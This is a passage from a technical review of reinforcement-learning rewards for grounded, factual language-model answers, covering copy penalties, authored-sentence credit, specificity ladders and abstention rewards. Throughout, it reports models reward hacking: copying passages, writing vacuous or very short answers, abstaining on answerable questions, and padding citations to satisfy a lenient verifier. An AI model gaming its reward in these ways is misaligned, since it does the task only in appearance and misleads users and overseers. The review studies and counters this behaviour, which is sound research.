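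Without a KL penalty, GRPO pushed the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. Copying nearly doubled, answers shrank from about 74 words to 14, and exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. By the end, 81 percent of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't account for the whole rise in the reward, because at the original support rates even an entirely copied answer would average only 95.8. The policy must also have shifted toward sentences more likely to be supported, which is easier in a shorter answer.

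Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) learned a different shortcut. Its answers averaged 7.6 words and copied very little. The most frequent sentences in them were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The answers earned an average reward of 99.8 but had an exact match of 0.5 percent.

The KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, kept Qwen's copying at its original level. But abstentions rose from 6.1 to 14.7 percent, answers became shorter, and more of their sentences were vacuous. The researchers argue that no other weight would solve the problem, though they tested only 0.04 and zero. Their reasoning is that the best policy under a KL penalty still favors whatever raises the reward, so a heavier penalty reduces both the shortcut and the benefit.

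The copy penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the share of copied words from the reward. The researchers set $\lambda$ to the gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ on the training questions, 0.071 for this model, so that copying would bring no advantage. Copying fell to 11.8 percent, but the trained model abstained on 64.5 percent of questions. An abstention such as "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, and the checker usually accepts it. The average score was 92.0, so with this many abstentions, they must have averaged at least 87. An entirely copied answer would earn about 0.96 without the penalty and 0.89 with it, so abstaining became more rewarding than copying. These abstentions probably also account for much of the high share of vacuous sentences. Across all the models and question sets in the study, 47 percent of the abstentions under this penalty were on questions that the passages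 answered at least in part.

DPO also increased copying. For the last row of the table, the two answers in each pair had nearly the same share of copied words and number of sentences, but copying still rose from 38.8 to 44.9 percent. Matching pairs, the usual remedy for length bias, therefore limits the increase in copying but doesn't prevent it.

Models made most of these measurements and could have misjudged whether the outputs were grounded. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program identifies which features of the request determined the decision. One of the rewards checked only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient,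 so the model began citing about eight, in one case when only three mattered. Its score on this check ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. Citing extra features resembles citing many table cells when one would be enough.

### Crediting only what the model writes

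GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, which makes copying harder to remove. The researchers examined how GRPO would change the likelihood of sentences in answers sampled before training. Among the sentences it would affect, GRPO would make more likely 72.0 percent of the copied ones, 75.5 percent of the authored ones that were supported and informative, 58.8 percent of the vacuous ones, and 20.7 percent of the unsupported ones. GRPO can therefore distinguish supported from unsupported sentences to some extent, but it hardly distinguishes copied sentences from supported, informative authored ones.

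Authored-Sentence Credit, or ASC, is the paper's remedy. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Copying: fewer than half of its words are in runs of five or more words taken from the passages.
- Vacuity: the checker does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question.
- Support: the checker gives a probability $p$ above 0.5 that the passages support the sentence.

A sentence earns 0 if it fails any of the three tests. Otherwise it earns $1-\ln p/\ln 0.5$, which is 0.26 for $p=0.6$, 0.85 for $p=0.9$ and 1 for $p=1$. The method then standardizes the credits of all the sentences in all the answers to a question, so it compares each sentence individually with all the others, not just as part of its answer.

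Suppose the policy writes two answers about the treaty, and the checker gives both informative, supported sentences a probability of 0.9.

| Answer | Sentence | Result | GRPO advantage | ASC credit | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in the 1980s. | Copied | +1.00 | 0 | −0.82 |
| A | Both governments signed a treaty. | Vacuous | +1.00 | 0 | −0.82 |
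| A | Geneva hosted the signing. | Passes | +1.00 | 0.85 | +1.22 |
| B | They signed it in Geneva during the 1980s. | Passes | −1.00 | 0.85 | +1.22 |
| B | The date was 14 March 1987. | Unsupported | −1.00 | 0 | −0.82 |

GRPO makes every sentence in answer A more likely because the checker accepts all three. It makes the best sentence in answer B less likely because an invented date follows it. ASC makes the two good sentences more likely and the rest less likely. A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any other sentence in the group receives credit.

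The researchers trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of them not used in training, for a total of 20 settings. They compared ASC with the KL penalty, the copy penalty and a sentence reward, which also scores sentences separately but credits any that the checker supports. All the methods used a KL penalty. A different model, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), judged the authored sentences. The table shows results for two of the models, averaged over the five question sets.

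| Model and training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), untrained | 17.9% | 1.06 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
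| GRPO with KL penalty | 12.5% | 1.10 | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Copy penalty | 12.2% | 1.41 | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Sentence reward | 10.7% | 1.04 | 42.6% | 4.0% |
| ASC | 10.9% | 1.57 | 24.8% | 0.7% |

Across the 20 settings, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38 percent and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46 percent. The other methods cut the error rate by 31 to 36 percent, so ASC's main advantage is that the models keep writing. The number of unsupported authored sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20 settings, so adding safe sentences doesn't fully explain the lower error rate.

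The results for Llama make the ordinary rewards look better than the paper's argument suggests. With a KL penalty, GRPO cut the error rate by almost a third, while the model wrote about as many supported sentences as before and copied only slightly more. The paper still counts most such results as shortcuts, because it defines a shortcut as a rise of 3 points in copying, vacuous sentences or abstentions, or a fall of more than 15 percent in length. By that definition, the methods other than ASC took a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases, or in 29 if the threshold is 10 points instead of 3. ASC took no shortcuts with either threshold.

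In the Qwen3.5-9B version, removing ASC's copying test raised the share of copied words from 22.2 to 33.3 percent. Removing the vacuity test doubled the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. When all the sentences in an answer shared one advantage again, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five question sets.

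Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it smaller. For each of 250 ELI5 questions answered by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), they checked one random authored sentence from the untrained model and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found 33.2 percent of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8 percent for ASC. This is a relative reduction of about 25 percent, whereas Gemma's verdicts on the same model and question set gave a reduction of 38 percent.

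Overall answer quality seems to have stayed about the same. Two judge models preferred ASC's answers to the untrained model's in 51.0 and 49.1 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, and exact match changed by less than one point for every model. But none of the three tests checks whether a sentence is relevant, so a supported sentence that doesn't address the question can earn full credit. In one published example, the ASC model answered a question about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, then added a long supported sentence about whether jackpot winners can choose a lump sum or annual payments.

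The method also gives no credit for abstaining, even when abstaining is right. In 85 percent of the cases where the untrained models had abstained, the judge found that the passages didn't answer the question. The models trained with ASC answered most of these questions anyway, and the judge usually preferred the abstention. The method also counts a close paraphrase as authored, and the researchers ran each competing method only once per model. They looked for signs that the policy had learned to stay just under the copying threshold and found none. After training, 9.2 percent of its authored sentences were just below the threshold, compared with 11.3 percent before.

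### The case for copying

Readers have good reason to want quotations, because they seldom open sources. A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked on a chatbot's references less than 25 percent of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT did best, with a click rate of about 12 percent. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing relevant excerpts in the answer to make checking easier.

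Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured how long people take to check whether cited sources support a sentence. They had GPT-4 build answers from exact quotations and then reword them to different degrees, and annotators timed their own checks. Simply paraphrasing the quotations increased the time by more than 40 percent. When GPT-4 answered without sources and another system added citations afterwards, checking took about three times as long as with quotations.

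The annotators nevertheless rated the reworded answers as more useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations that described one director as Argentine and the other as British without answering the question, while a condensed version began with "No". Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotation mainly where checking matters most, such as medical advice.

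A claim can still go beyond the quotation placed next to it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, found that Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0 percent of its clinical claims but fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. For example, a quotation that gives only the decade of a treaty doesn't support an exact date. If the quotation is itself the answer, there is no separate claim that could go beyond it.

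Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, take this idea furthest by training models to copy more. They had noticed that, among six models in RAGTruth, those that copied more from their passages hallucinated less. To build training data, they used three prompts that produce answers with a lot of copied text. One has the model select relevant sentences and put them in order, another adds short transitions, and the third revises a draft until enough of it comes from the passage. They filtered the answers for support, relevance and fluency, and a judge model picked the best one. DPO training used that answer as the chosen response and ordinary answers as the rejected ones.

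The method needed only 365 questions with passages, each yielding about five pairs. Long and colleagues tested the method on FaithEval, where the passages deliberately contradict well-known facts and the correct answers follow the passages. Llama 3 (8 billion) reached 92.8 percent, against 80.2 percent for the best competing method. Across three models, the lead ranged from 12.2 to 24.5 points.

The lead probably overstates what copying contributes. FaithEval supplied 241 of the 365 training questions (Long and colleagues tested on the rest of FaithEval), while the competing methods had trained on other data. The largest lead, for Llama 3.1, is over two methods that involve no training. The procedure also appends the correct answer to the chosen text and wrong answers to some of the rejected texts. Without this step, accuracy often fell almost to the untrained model's level. But copying did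 help. A version that built the pairs only from ordinary answers did worse on all three parts of ConFiQA, which also tests models with altered facts but supplied no training questions.

Copying works best when a sentence in the passage states the answer. On biomedical questions where expert annotators immediately agreed, accuracy rose from 75.5 to 86.9 percent for Llama 3 and from 76.8 to 84.6 percent for Llama 3.1. On questions where they initially disagreed, it rose from 48.9 to 51.3 percent for one model and fell from 46.4 to 44.9 percent for the other. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained this way may reproduce errors and bias in its sources. If the treaty passage gave the wrong decade, the model would repeat it, a behavior that FaithEval rewards.

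These results don't contradict *Copying Is Not Grounding*, because the two projects measure different things. Copying helps a model follow its passage, but it can't make the sentences a model writes itself more reliable. In the ASC paper's experiment, the policy that copied most lost about two fifths of the correct short answers. This casts doubt on the paper's concession that plain support rewards already suit applications that prefer quotation. A developer who wants quotations needs a reward for choosing the passage that answers the question. GopherCite's raters provided one by judging whether an answer was plausible as well as supported.

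### Paying for what an answer should contain

Wang and colleagues also used their coverage checklists as a reward, because none of the penalties above specifies what a good answer would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of required and optional points for every question, and a third model merged the two lists. The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points that an answer covers. Optional points can add at most 0.2, and only if the answer covers every required point. If a treaty question has four required points and two optional ones, an answer that covers three required points scores 0.6, and one that covers all four plus one optional point scores 0.9.

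They compared their all-or-nothing reward, in which $G$ is 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, with a reward for coverage alone and with two combinations. The fuller combination is

$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,W,$$

where $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The simpler one is $0.5\,G+0.5\,C$. CL-bench, in the table, is a test of using supplied context, also scored with checklists. The last column gives the win rate in creative writing against a fixed model.

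| Model and reward | Every sentence supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| Support and coverage | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| All three terms | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
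| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| Support and coverage | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| All three terms | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect to rewarding support alone. For Qwen, it more than doubled the number of factual sentences and cut the share of answers without an unsupported sentence by more than half. The reward with all three terms improved support, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing for both models, though the Llama-based model's answers contained slightly fewer factual sentences than before. Some of the gains are small, such as the rise from 4.6 to 5.8 percent in creative writing, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error. The CL-bench gains may also be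 partly due to the benchmark and the training both using checklists.

For the Llama-based model, the simpler combination may be the better choice. With it, half of the model's answers were fully supported and coverage was almost the same as with the fuller combination, though the model's creative writing got worse. This lead would be smaller using the figures in the paper's appendix, where the fuller combination averages 45.1 percent for support and 43.6 percent for coverage.

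The formula helps explain why the combinations made Qwen's answers longer. If a question has five required points, covering one more adds 0.064 to the reward. An unsupported sentence subtracts 0.5, but only if the rest of the answer is fully supported. If the rest is fully supported 27 percent of the time, adding the point raises the expected reward whenever the policy is more than about 53 percent likely to get it right. If the rest is fully supported 80 percent of the time, that likelihood must be at least 84 percent. Once an answer contains one invention, further inventions don't lower the reward, so a weak model has an incentive to guess. An answer that covers every point, beats the reference and includes an invented date for the treaty scores 0.5, the same as an abstention that counts as fully supported.

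According to the paper's text, the main coverage figure is "gated by grounding", meaning that an answer with an unsupported sentence gets no credit for coverage. But the figures in the table can't have been gated. Untrained Qwen has a coverage of 45.9 percent, although only 21.4 percent of its answers would have qualified for any credit, and averaging the ungated scores in the appendix gives the same 45.9 percent. Gating could reverse the result. If coverage and support were independent within each question set, gated coverage would have risen from about 11 to 18 percent after training on support alone.

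In the appendix's results, about 70 percent of the drop in Qwen's coverage comes from biographies written from memory, where coverage fell from 39 to 4 percent. But coverage there fell below 5 percent under every reward, including the reward for coverage alone, so that drop isn't specific to the support reward. Over the other three question sets, coverage fell only from 48 to 43 percent. The clearest loss is on questions with supplied documents, where coverage fell from 60 to 43 percent and both judge models found a large decline.

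The loss is much more consistent for the Llama-based model, whose coverage fell on all four question sets. Its exact size is uncertain because the appendix swaps the main table's figures for training on support alone and training with added bonuses for detail and preference. Depending on which is right, training on support alone cut this model's coverage by 39 or 55 percent. Either loss is large, so the case for adding a coverage term doesn't depend on Qwen's biographies.

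The next table sets the shortcuts beside the rewards that invite them and the repairs that researchers have tried.

| Shortcut | Reward that invites it | Repair tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the passages | Support precision when the policy has passages | Copy penalty; credit for authored sentences only | The penalty led Qwen3.5-9B to abstain on most questions; the credit reduced copying without this |
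| Brevity | All-or-nothing support; support precision with a weak or absent KL penalty | Stronger KL penalty; penalty for very short answers; checklist of points | Checklists restored coverage, but usually with fewer fully supported answers |
| Vacuous sentences | Support precision, including with a KL or copy penalty | No credit for sentences that the question alone supports | Fewer vacuous sentences, and more informative ones |
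| Irrelevant facts | Support precision, especially with a bonus for detail | Bonus for beating a reference answer | More relevant answers, but lower precision |
| Abstaining on answerable questions | Any reward whose checker accepts an abstention as supported | No credit for abstaining | Almost no abstentions, even where the passages lacked the answer |

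## Rewarding the right level of detail and the choice to abstain

When the passage gives both Geneva and the 1980s, "Signed in Geneva in the 1980s" and "Signed in Geneva" have the same support precision, so training a policy on that score does not reward it for including the decade. A reward that favors the more useful answer needs to assign values to the specificity of each supported claim and to leaving a claim out.

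### Measuring specificity

A specificity ladder lists versions of one claim from the most specific to the least. For a treaty's date, the rungs could be 14 March 1987, 1987, the 1980s, the twentieth century and no date at all. Each version follows from the one above it, so moving down can't make the claim less likely to be true. The best rung is the most specific one that the evidence supports.

The simplest scoring method gives each level of detail a fixed weight. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang and colleagues), the source of the treaty example, gives an exact claim 1, a coarser version 0.6 and omission 0. These weights are easy to apply, but "in the 1980s" and "in the twentieth century" both get 0.6 as coarser versions, even though the first is more precise.

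Goren and colleagues instead measure how far a claim narrows the set of possible entities. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all entities of the relevant type and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the subset that fits claim $c$, the claim's information is

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

Scores range from 0 for a claim that fits everyone to 1 for a claim that fits only one person. Wikidata, a public database of facts, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28.

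For the treaty, suppose a database lists 100,000 international agreements.

| Date given | Agreements that fit | Information | Share of the exact date's information | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1987 | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| The 1980s | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| The twentieth century | 80,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

This measure gives almost no credit to a nearly empty claim. But it doesn't test relevance, so an obscure detail about the signing table could score higher than the decade. It also treats all entities as equally likely and depends on what the database contains. Goren and colleagues use it only to evaluate answers, not to write them.

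### When an exact claim is worth the risk

The fixed weights become a utility once unsupported claims have a cost. For Huang and colleagues, any unsupported claim, exact or coarse, scores −1. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the evidence supports the exact claim and $p_c$ the probability that it supports the coarser one. The expected scores are

$$\text{exact: } 2p_e-1,\qquad \text{coarse: } 1.6\,p_c-1,\qquad \text{omitted: } 0.$$

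The exact claim therefore beats the coarser one when $p_e>0.8\,p_c$, and the coarser one beats silence when $p_c>0.625$.

Suppose the exact date of the treaty has a 0.55 probability of support and the decade has 0.95. The exact date has an expected score of 0.10, and the decade has 0.52. The exact date would need a probability above 0.76 to score higher than the decade. If the only alternative were to omit the date, 0.55 would be enough, because any probability above 0.5 favors including it. So the option of giving the decade changes the decision even when the model's confidence in the exact date stays the same.

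The best choice among the exact claim, the coarser claim and abstaining depends on the weight $\gamma$ given to coarser claims. The exact claim has a higher expected score than the coarser one when $p_e>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}p_c$, and the coarser one scores higher than abstaining when $p_c>\frac{1}{1+\gamma}$. With the table's weight of 0.22, the decade's expected score falls to 0.16, and the exact date is the better choice if its probability is above 0.58. With a weight of 0.9, that threshold is about 0.90. A historian checking a chronology and a reader who wants general background would reasonably choose different weights.

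### Editing finished answers

Huang and colleagues' program has no access to these probabilities, so it gives each version of a claim a support score. It keeps the exact version if its score is above one threshold, uses the coarser version if its score is above another, and otherwise deletes the claim. It sets the thresholds on held-out prompts to maximize the utility while keeping an upper confidence bound on the share of unsupported claims below 10 percent. That limit probably had little effect, since only 7.7 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4's unedited drafts lacked support.

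The table shows the results on LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers. The split between exact and coarse claims follows from the published totals and specificity scores.

| Treatment of the drafts | Support precision | Utility | Exact claims | Coarse claims | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 0.846 | 11,705 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep or drop whole answers | 98.3% | 0.607 | 7,365 | 0 | 4,340 |
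| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 | 10,823 | 0 | 882 |
| Ladder, preset thresholds | 99.3% | 0.852 | about 8,840 | about 2,110 | 757 |
| Ladder, calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 0.913 | about 10,820 | about 260 | 620 |
| Ladder, perfect knowledge of support | 100% | 0.936 | about 10,800 | about 250 | 649 |

Calibrated thresholds gave the best result that a real system could achieve, but deleting claims accounted for about five sixths of the gain in utility. The program replaced only about 2 percent of the claims with coarser versions. Even if it had known exactly which claims were supported, it would have found a supported coarser version for only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims. The rest were either wrong altogether or needed a vaguer version than the one the program proposed. With the preset thresholds, the program made more than 2,000 claims coarser, many of them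 unnecessarily, and lost most of the benefit.

In Selective Abstraction, a method from Goren and colleagues, the model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, scores those too, and keeps the most specific one above the threshold. It then combines the remaining claims into a new text. Raising the threshold lowers the risk, which is the share of remaining claims that a Wikipedia-based checker doesn't support. It also lowers coverage, which is the share of the original information that remains.

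Across five models, Selective Abstraction reduced the area under the curve of risk against coverage, where a smaller area is better, by an average of 20.7 percent on 183 biographies and 13.2 percent on 76 LongFact prompts, compared with deleting doubtful claims. The largest reduction was 35.61 percent, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Much of this benefit probably comes from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them. Compared with letting the model revise each doubtful claim freely, without a ladder, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of only 7.1 percent on biographies and 8.3 percent on LongFact, and one model did slightly worse with the ladder on biographies.

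Telling a model to match its detail to its confidence as it writes worked less well than Selective Abstraction. At the same coverage, risk was higher by an average of 12.0 points on biographies and 9.6 points on LongFact. This is an argument for training the behavior, since a plain instruction doesn't produce it.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add a statistical guarantee. A model answers the same question 100 times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The method then builds a series of growing sets, starting with the most common answer and adding others in order of their closeness to it. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. For each set, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes those outside, so larger sets lead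 to vaguer claims.

Questions with known answers then determine how many of the 100 answers a claim has to cover. Call that number $\lambda$ and the resulting error rate on new questions $R(\lambda)$. The method tests each value statistically and keeps those for which

$$\Pr\big(R(\lambda)\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a developer can be 95 percent confident that at most 30 percent of the claims will be wrong. The guarantee applies to the average over questions like those used for calibration, not to any single answer. It also depends on a language model's labels for which claims are right. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy on the test half stayed within the guaranteed range.

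A claim can meet the guarantee by containing almost no information. Jiang and colleagues also trained a rewriter on calibrated examples, partly with DPO, to adjust claims to a requested level of confidence. It did not change the founding date of the United States at any level shown, but it changed Miguel Díaz's birth date from May 8, 1994 to the year 1994 at a moderate level, and to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" at a higher one. If a checker accepted that last version, a fixed weight of 0.6 would give it the same reward as the year.

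None of these three methods trains the answering model on a reward for specificity. Huang et al. and Goren et al. edit finished answers, and Jiang et al. train a separate rewriter.

### Training a model to choose the level

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, train the answering model by imitation. A user asks for a biography and specifies what share of it must be correct. To make training examples, the researchers took a model's own biographies and deleted the facts it was least confident about until the rest met the target. Without training, 5.5 percent of Mistral-7B's biographies were at least 90 percent correct and none were entirely correct. After training, the model met the 90 percent target 12.6 percent of the time and the 100 percent target 23.6 percent of the time. Any entirely correct biography also meets the 90 percent target, so the trained model would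 have met that target more often by writing as if the target were 100 percent. The examples also teach the model only to delete facts, not to make them less specific, such as by giving a decade instead of a day.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) comes closer to the full ladder. It estimates a model's knowledge from whether its repeated answers agree and whether it recognizes the right answer among wrong ones. To test recognition, the method takes correct answers to each question at several levels of detail and compares each answer with 20 distractors at the same level. A level passes only if the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than all 20 distractors. The training target is the finest level that passes, provided that all the coarser levels pass too. A model that can pick out "jazz" but not "bebop" would learn to answer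 "jazz". Because the target depends on what the model can recognize, the method should avoid the problem Lin and colleagues found, where training on examples full of unfamiliar facts taught a model to make facts up.

The clearest case of reinforcement learning with a specificity reward is *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026), which had a model name the main object in a picture without a list of options. Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) gave a generic answer, such as "dog" for a Samoyed, 39.4 percent of the time for flowers, dishes and pet breeds, and 74.5 percent of the time for car and aircraft models. It could often have given more detail, because the best of 64 attempts was usually much more specific.

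SpeciaRL uses GRPO with ten answers per image. A judge model puts each answer into one of six categories, from worst to best: wrong, abstaining, generic, closely related but too broad, exact, or more specific than the label. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it is at least as specific as either the label or the best correct answer in its group, and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a golden-winged warbler, "bird" gets 1 if no other answer in the group is better, but 0 if another answer is "warbler".

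They trained on 3,000 pictures of birds and tested on flowers, food and pets.

| Training | Exact or finer | Slightly too broad | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 4.3% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| None, with the prompt "Be specific" | 51.2% | 6.2% | 22.4% | 16.8% |
| Reward for exact answers only | 56.8% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Fixed rewards: exact 1, slightly too broad 0.75, generic 0.5 | 64.7% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
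| SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 5.1% | 10.7% | 15.2% |

Rewarding only exact answers increased the number of wrong ones, while partial credit for broader answers reduced it. SpeciaRL scores highest on the paper's own measure, which combines specificity and correctness, but its 0.883 is only slightly above the fixed rewards' 0.878. The fixed rewards score higher on Huang and colleagues' utility, at about 0.66 against 0.63 for SpeciaRL, when both kinds of broader answer are counted as coarse. On cars and aircraft, SpeciaRL made answers more specific but also raised the share of wrong ones from 8.1 to 14.5 percent.

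For text, the most useful result is that partial credit for a correct but broader answer can reduce errors. SpeciaRL's moving target is riskier because it counts a lucky guess as evidence of knowledge. Suppose a policy can correctly date a treaty to the 1980s but can only guess the year, with a one in ten chance of being right. In a group of ten answers, eight give a guessed year and two give the decade. The decade earns nothing if any guess is right, which happens 57 percent of the time, so it earns 0.43 on average, while a guess earns 0.1. But in a group of 64 with 62 guesses, at least one guess is almost always right, so the decade earns about 0.001 on average and a guess still earns 0.1. The reward would then favor guessing. Angheben and colleagues found that 15 answers per image worked worse than ten, though they suggest a different cause.

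Text models also start with a different fault. Earlier work cited by Goren and colleagues found that language models tend to be too specific when they answer factual questions. Rewarding more specific answers could make this worse, unless errors are penalized more than in SpeciaRL, where a wrong answer and an overly broad one can both receive a reward of 0.

Huang and colleagues' utility includes such a penalty. None of the works described here uses this utility to train a policy, but the calculation is simple. In this example, the question asks where and when the two governments signed the treaty, and the passage gives Geneva and the decade.

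| Sampled answer | Place | Time | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, in the 1980s | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +1.39 |
| Geneva | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.51 |
| Geneva, on 14 March 1987 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.95 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

This produces the ranking that support precision fails to produce. It works because the question determines which two things to score. When the program edits a draft, the claims in the draft are the things to score. A policy that writes freely chooses its own claims, so a reward that added up their scores would encourage padding. A training reward would therefore need something like the checklists that Wang and colleagues used for coverage in *From Refuse to Richness*.

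It would also need protection against hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\!\big(-c\,\max(0,\,n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})\big),$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, such as "a red or orange car", and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance of one to three per caption. With $c=0.5$, two phrases over the allowance cut the reward to 37 percent. The penalty finds these phrases by matching patterns of words, so a policy could probably still get away with "a brightly colored car".

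### Setting a price for "I don't know"

Abstention is the bottom rung for a whole answer. In earlier sections it was a side effect, as when a penalty for copying made Qwen3.5-9B decline most questions. A developer can instead give it an explicit value. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $-w$, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right exceeds

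$$\frac{a+w}{1+w}.$$

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Small bonus for abstaining | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Penalty for abstaining | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| Neutral abstention | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Large bonus for abstaining | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| Very costly errors | 1 | 0 | −100 | 99% |

A model that is 55 percent sure of the treaty's exact date should give the date if abstention is neutral and abstain if abstention earns 0.5. The last row follows *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which proposes a penalty of 100 in medical diagnosis and 1 in homework help.

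*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these values with GRPO. With neutral abstention, the average reward of a group is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention earns 0, which is above the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the 50 percent rule applies within each group. If abstentions earned −1, the same as wrong answers, GRPO would not favor them over invented answers.

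The table shows results for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents.

| Value of abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the value rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the value from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1.

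Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral value is best, but their main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If abstentions earned half a point, the model trained with the 0.5 bonus would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment is better evidence that developers can control abstention than that one abstention reward suits every use.

The neutral reward had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B when the model had no retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent and right ones from 22.7 to 18.6 percent, which is a good trade for a reader who can look elsewhere. The model declined the remaining questions, more than two thirds of the total.

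### Abstention that depends on the instructions

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the coverage checklists) gave a reward of only 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Their short training questions included mathematical problems, a quarter of which had no solution. The share of unsolvable test problems that Qwen3-4B recognized as unsolvable rose from 5.5 to 74.2 percent. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9 to 28.9 percent and right answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent.

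On SimpleQA, a much harder test, wrong answers fell from 70.6 to 13.0 percent and right ones from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. Only about 12 percent of the answers the model still gave were right. This poor accuracy is consistent with a reward that makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 10 percent.

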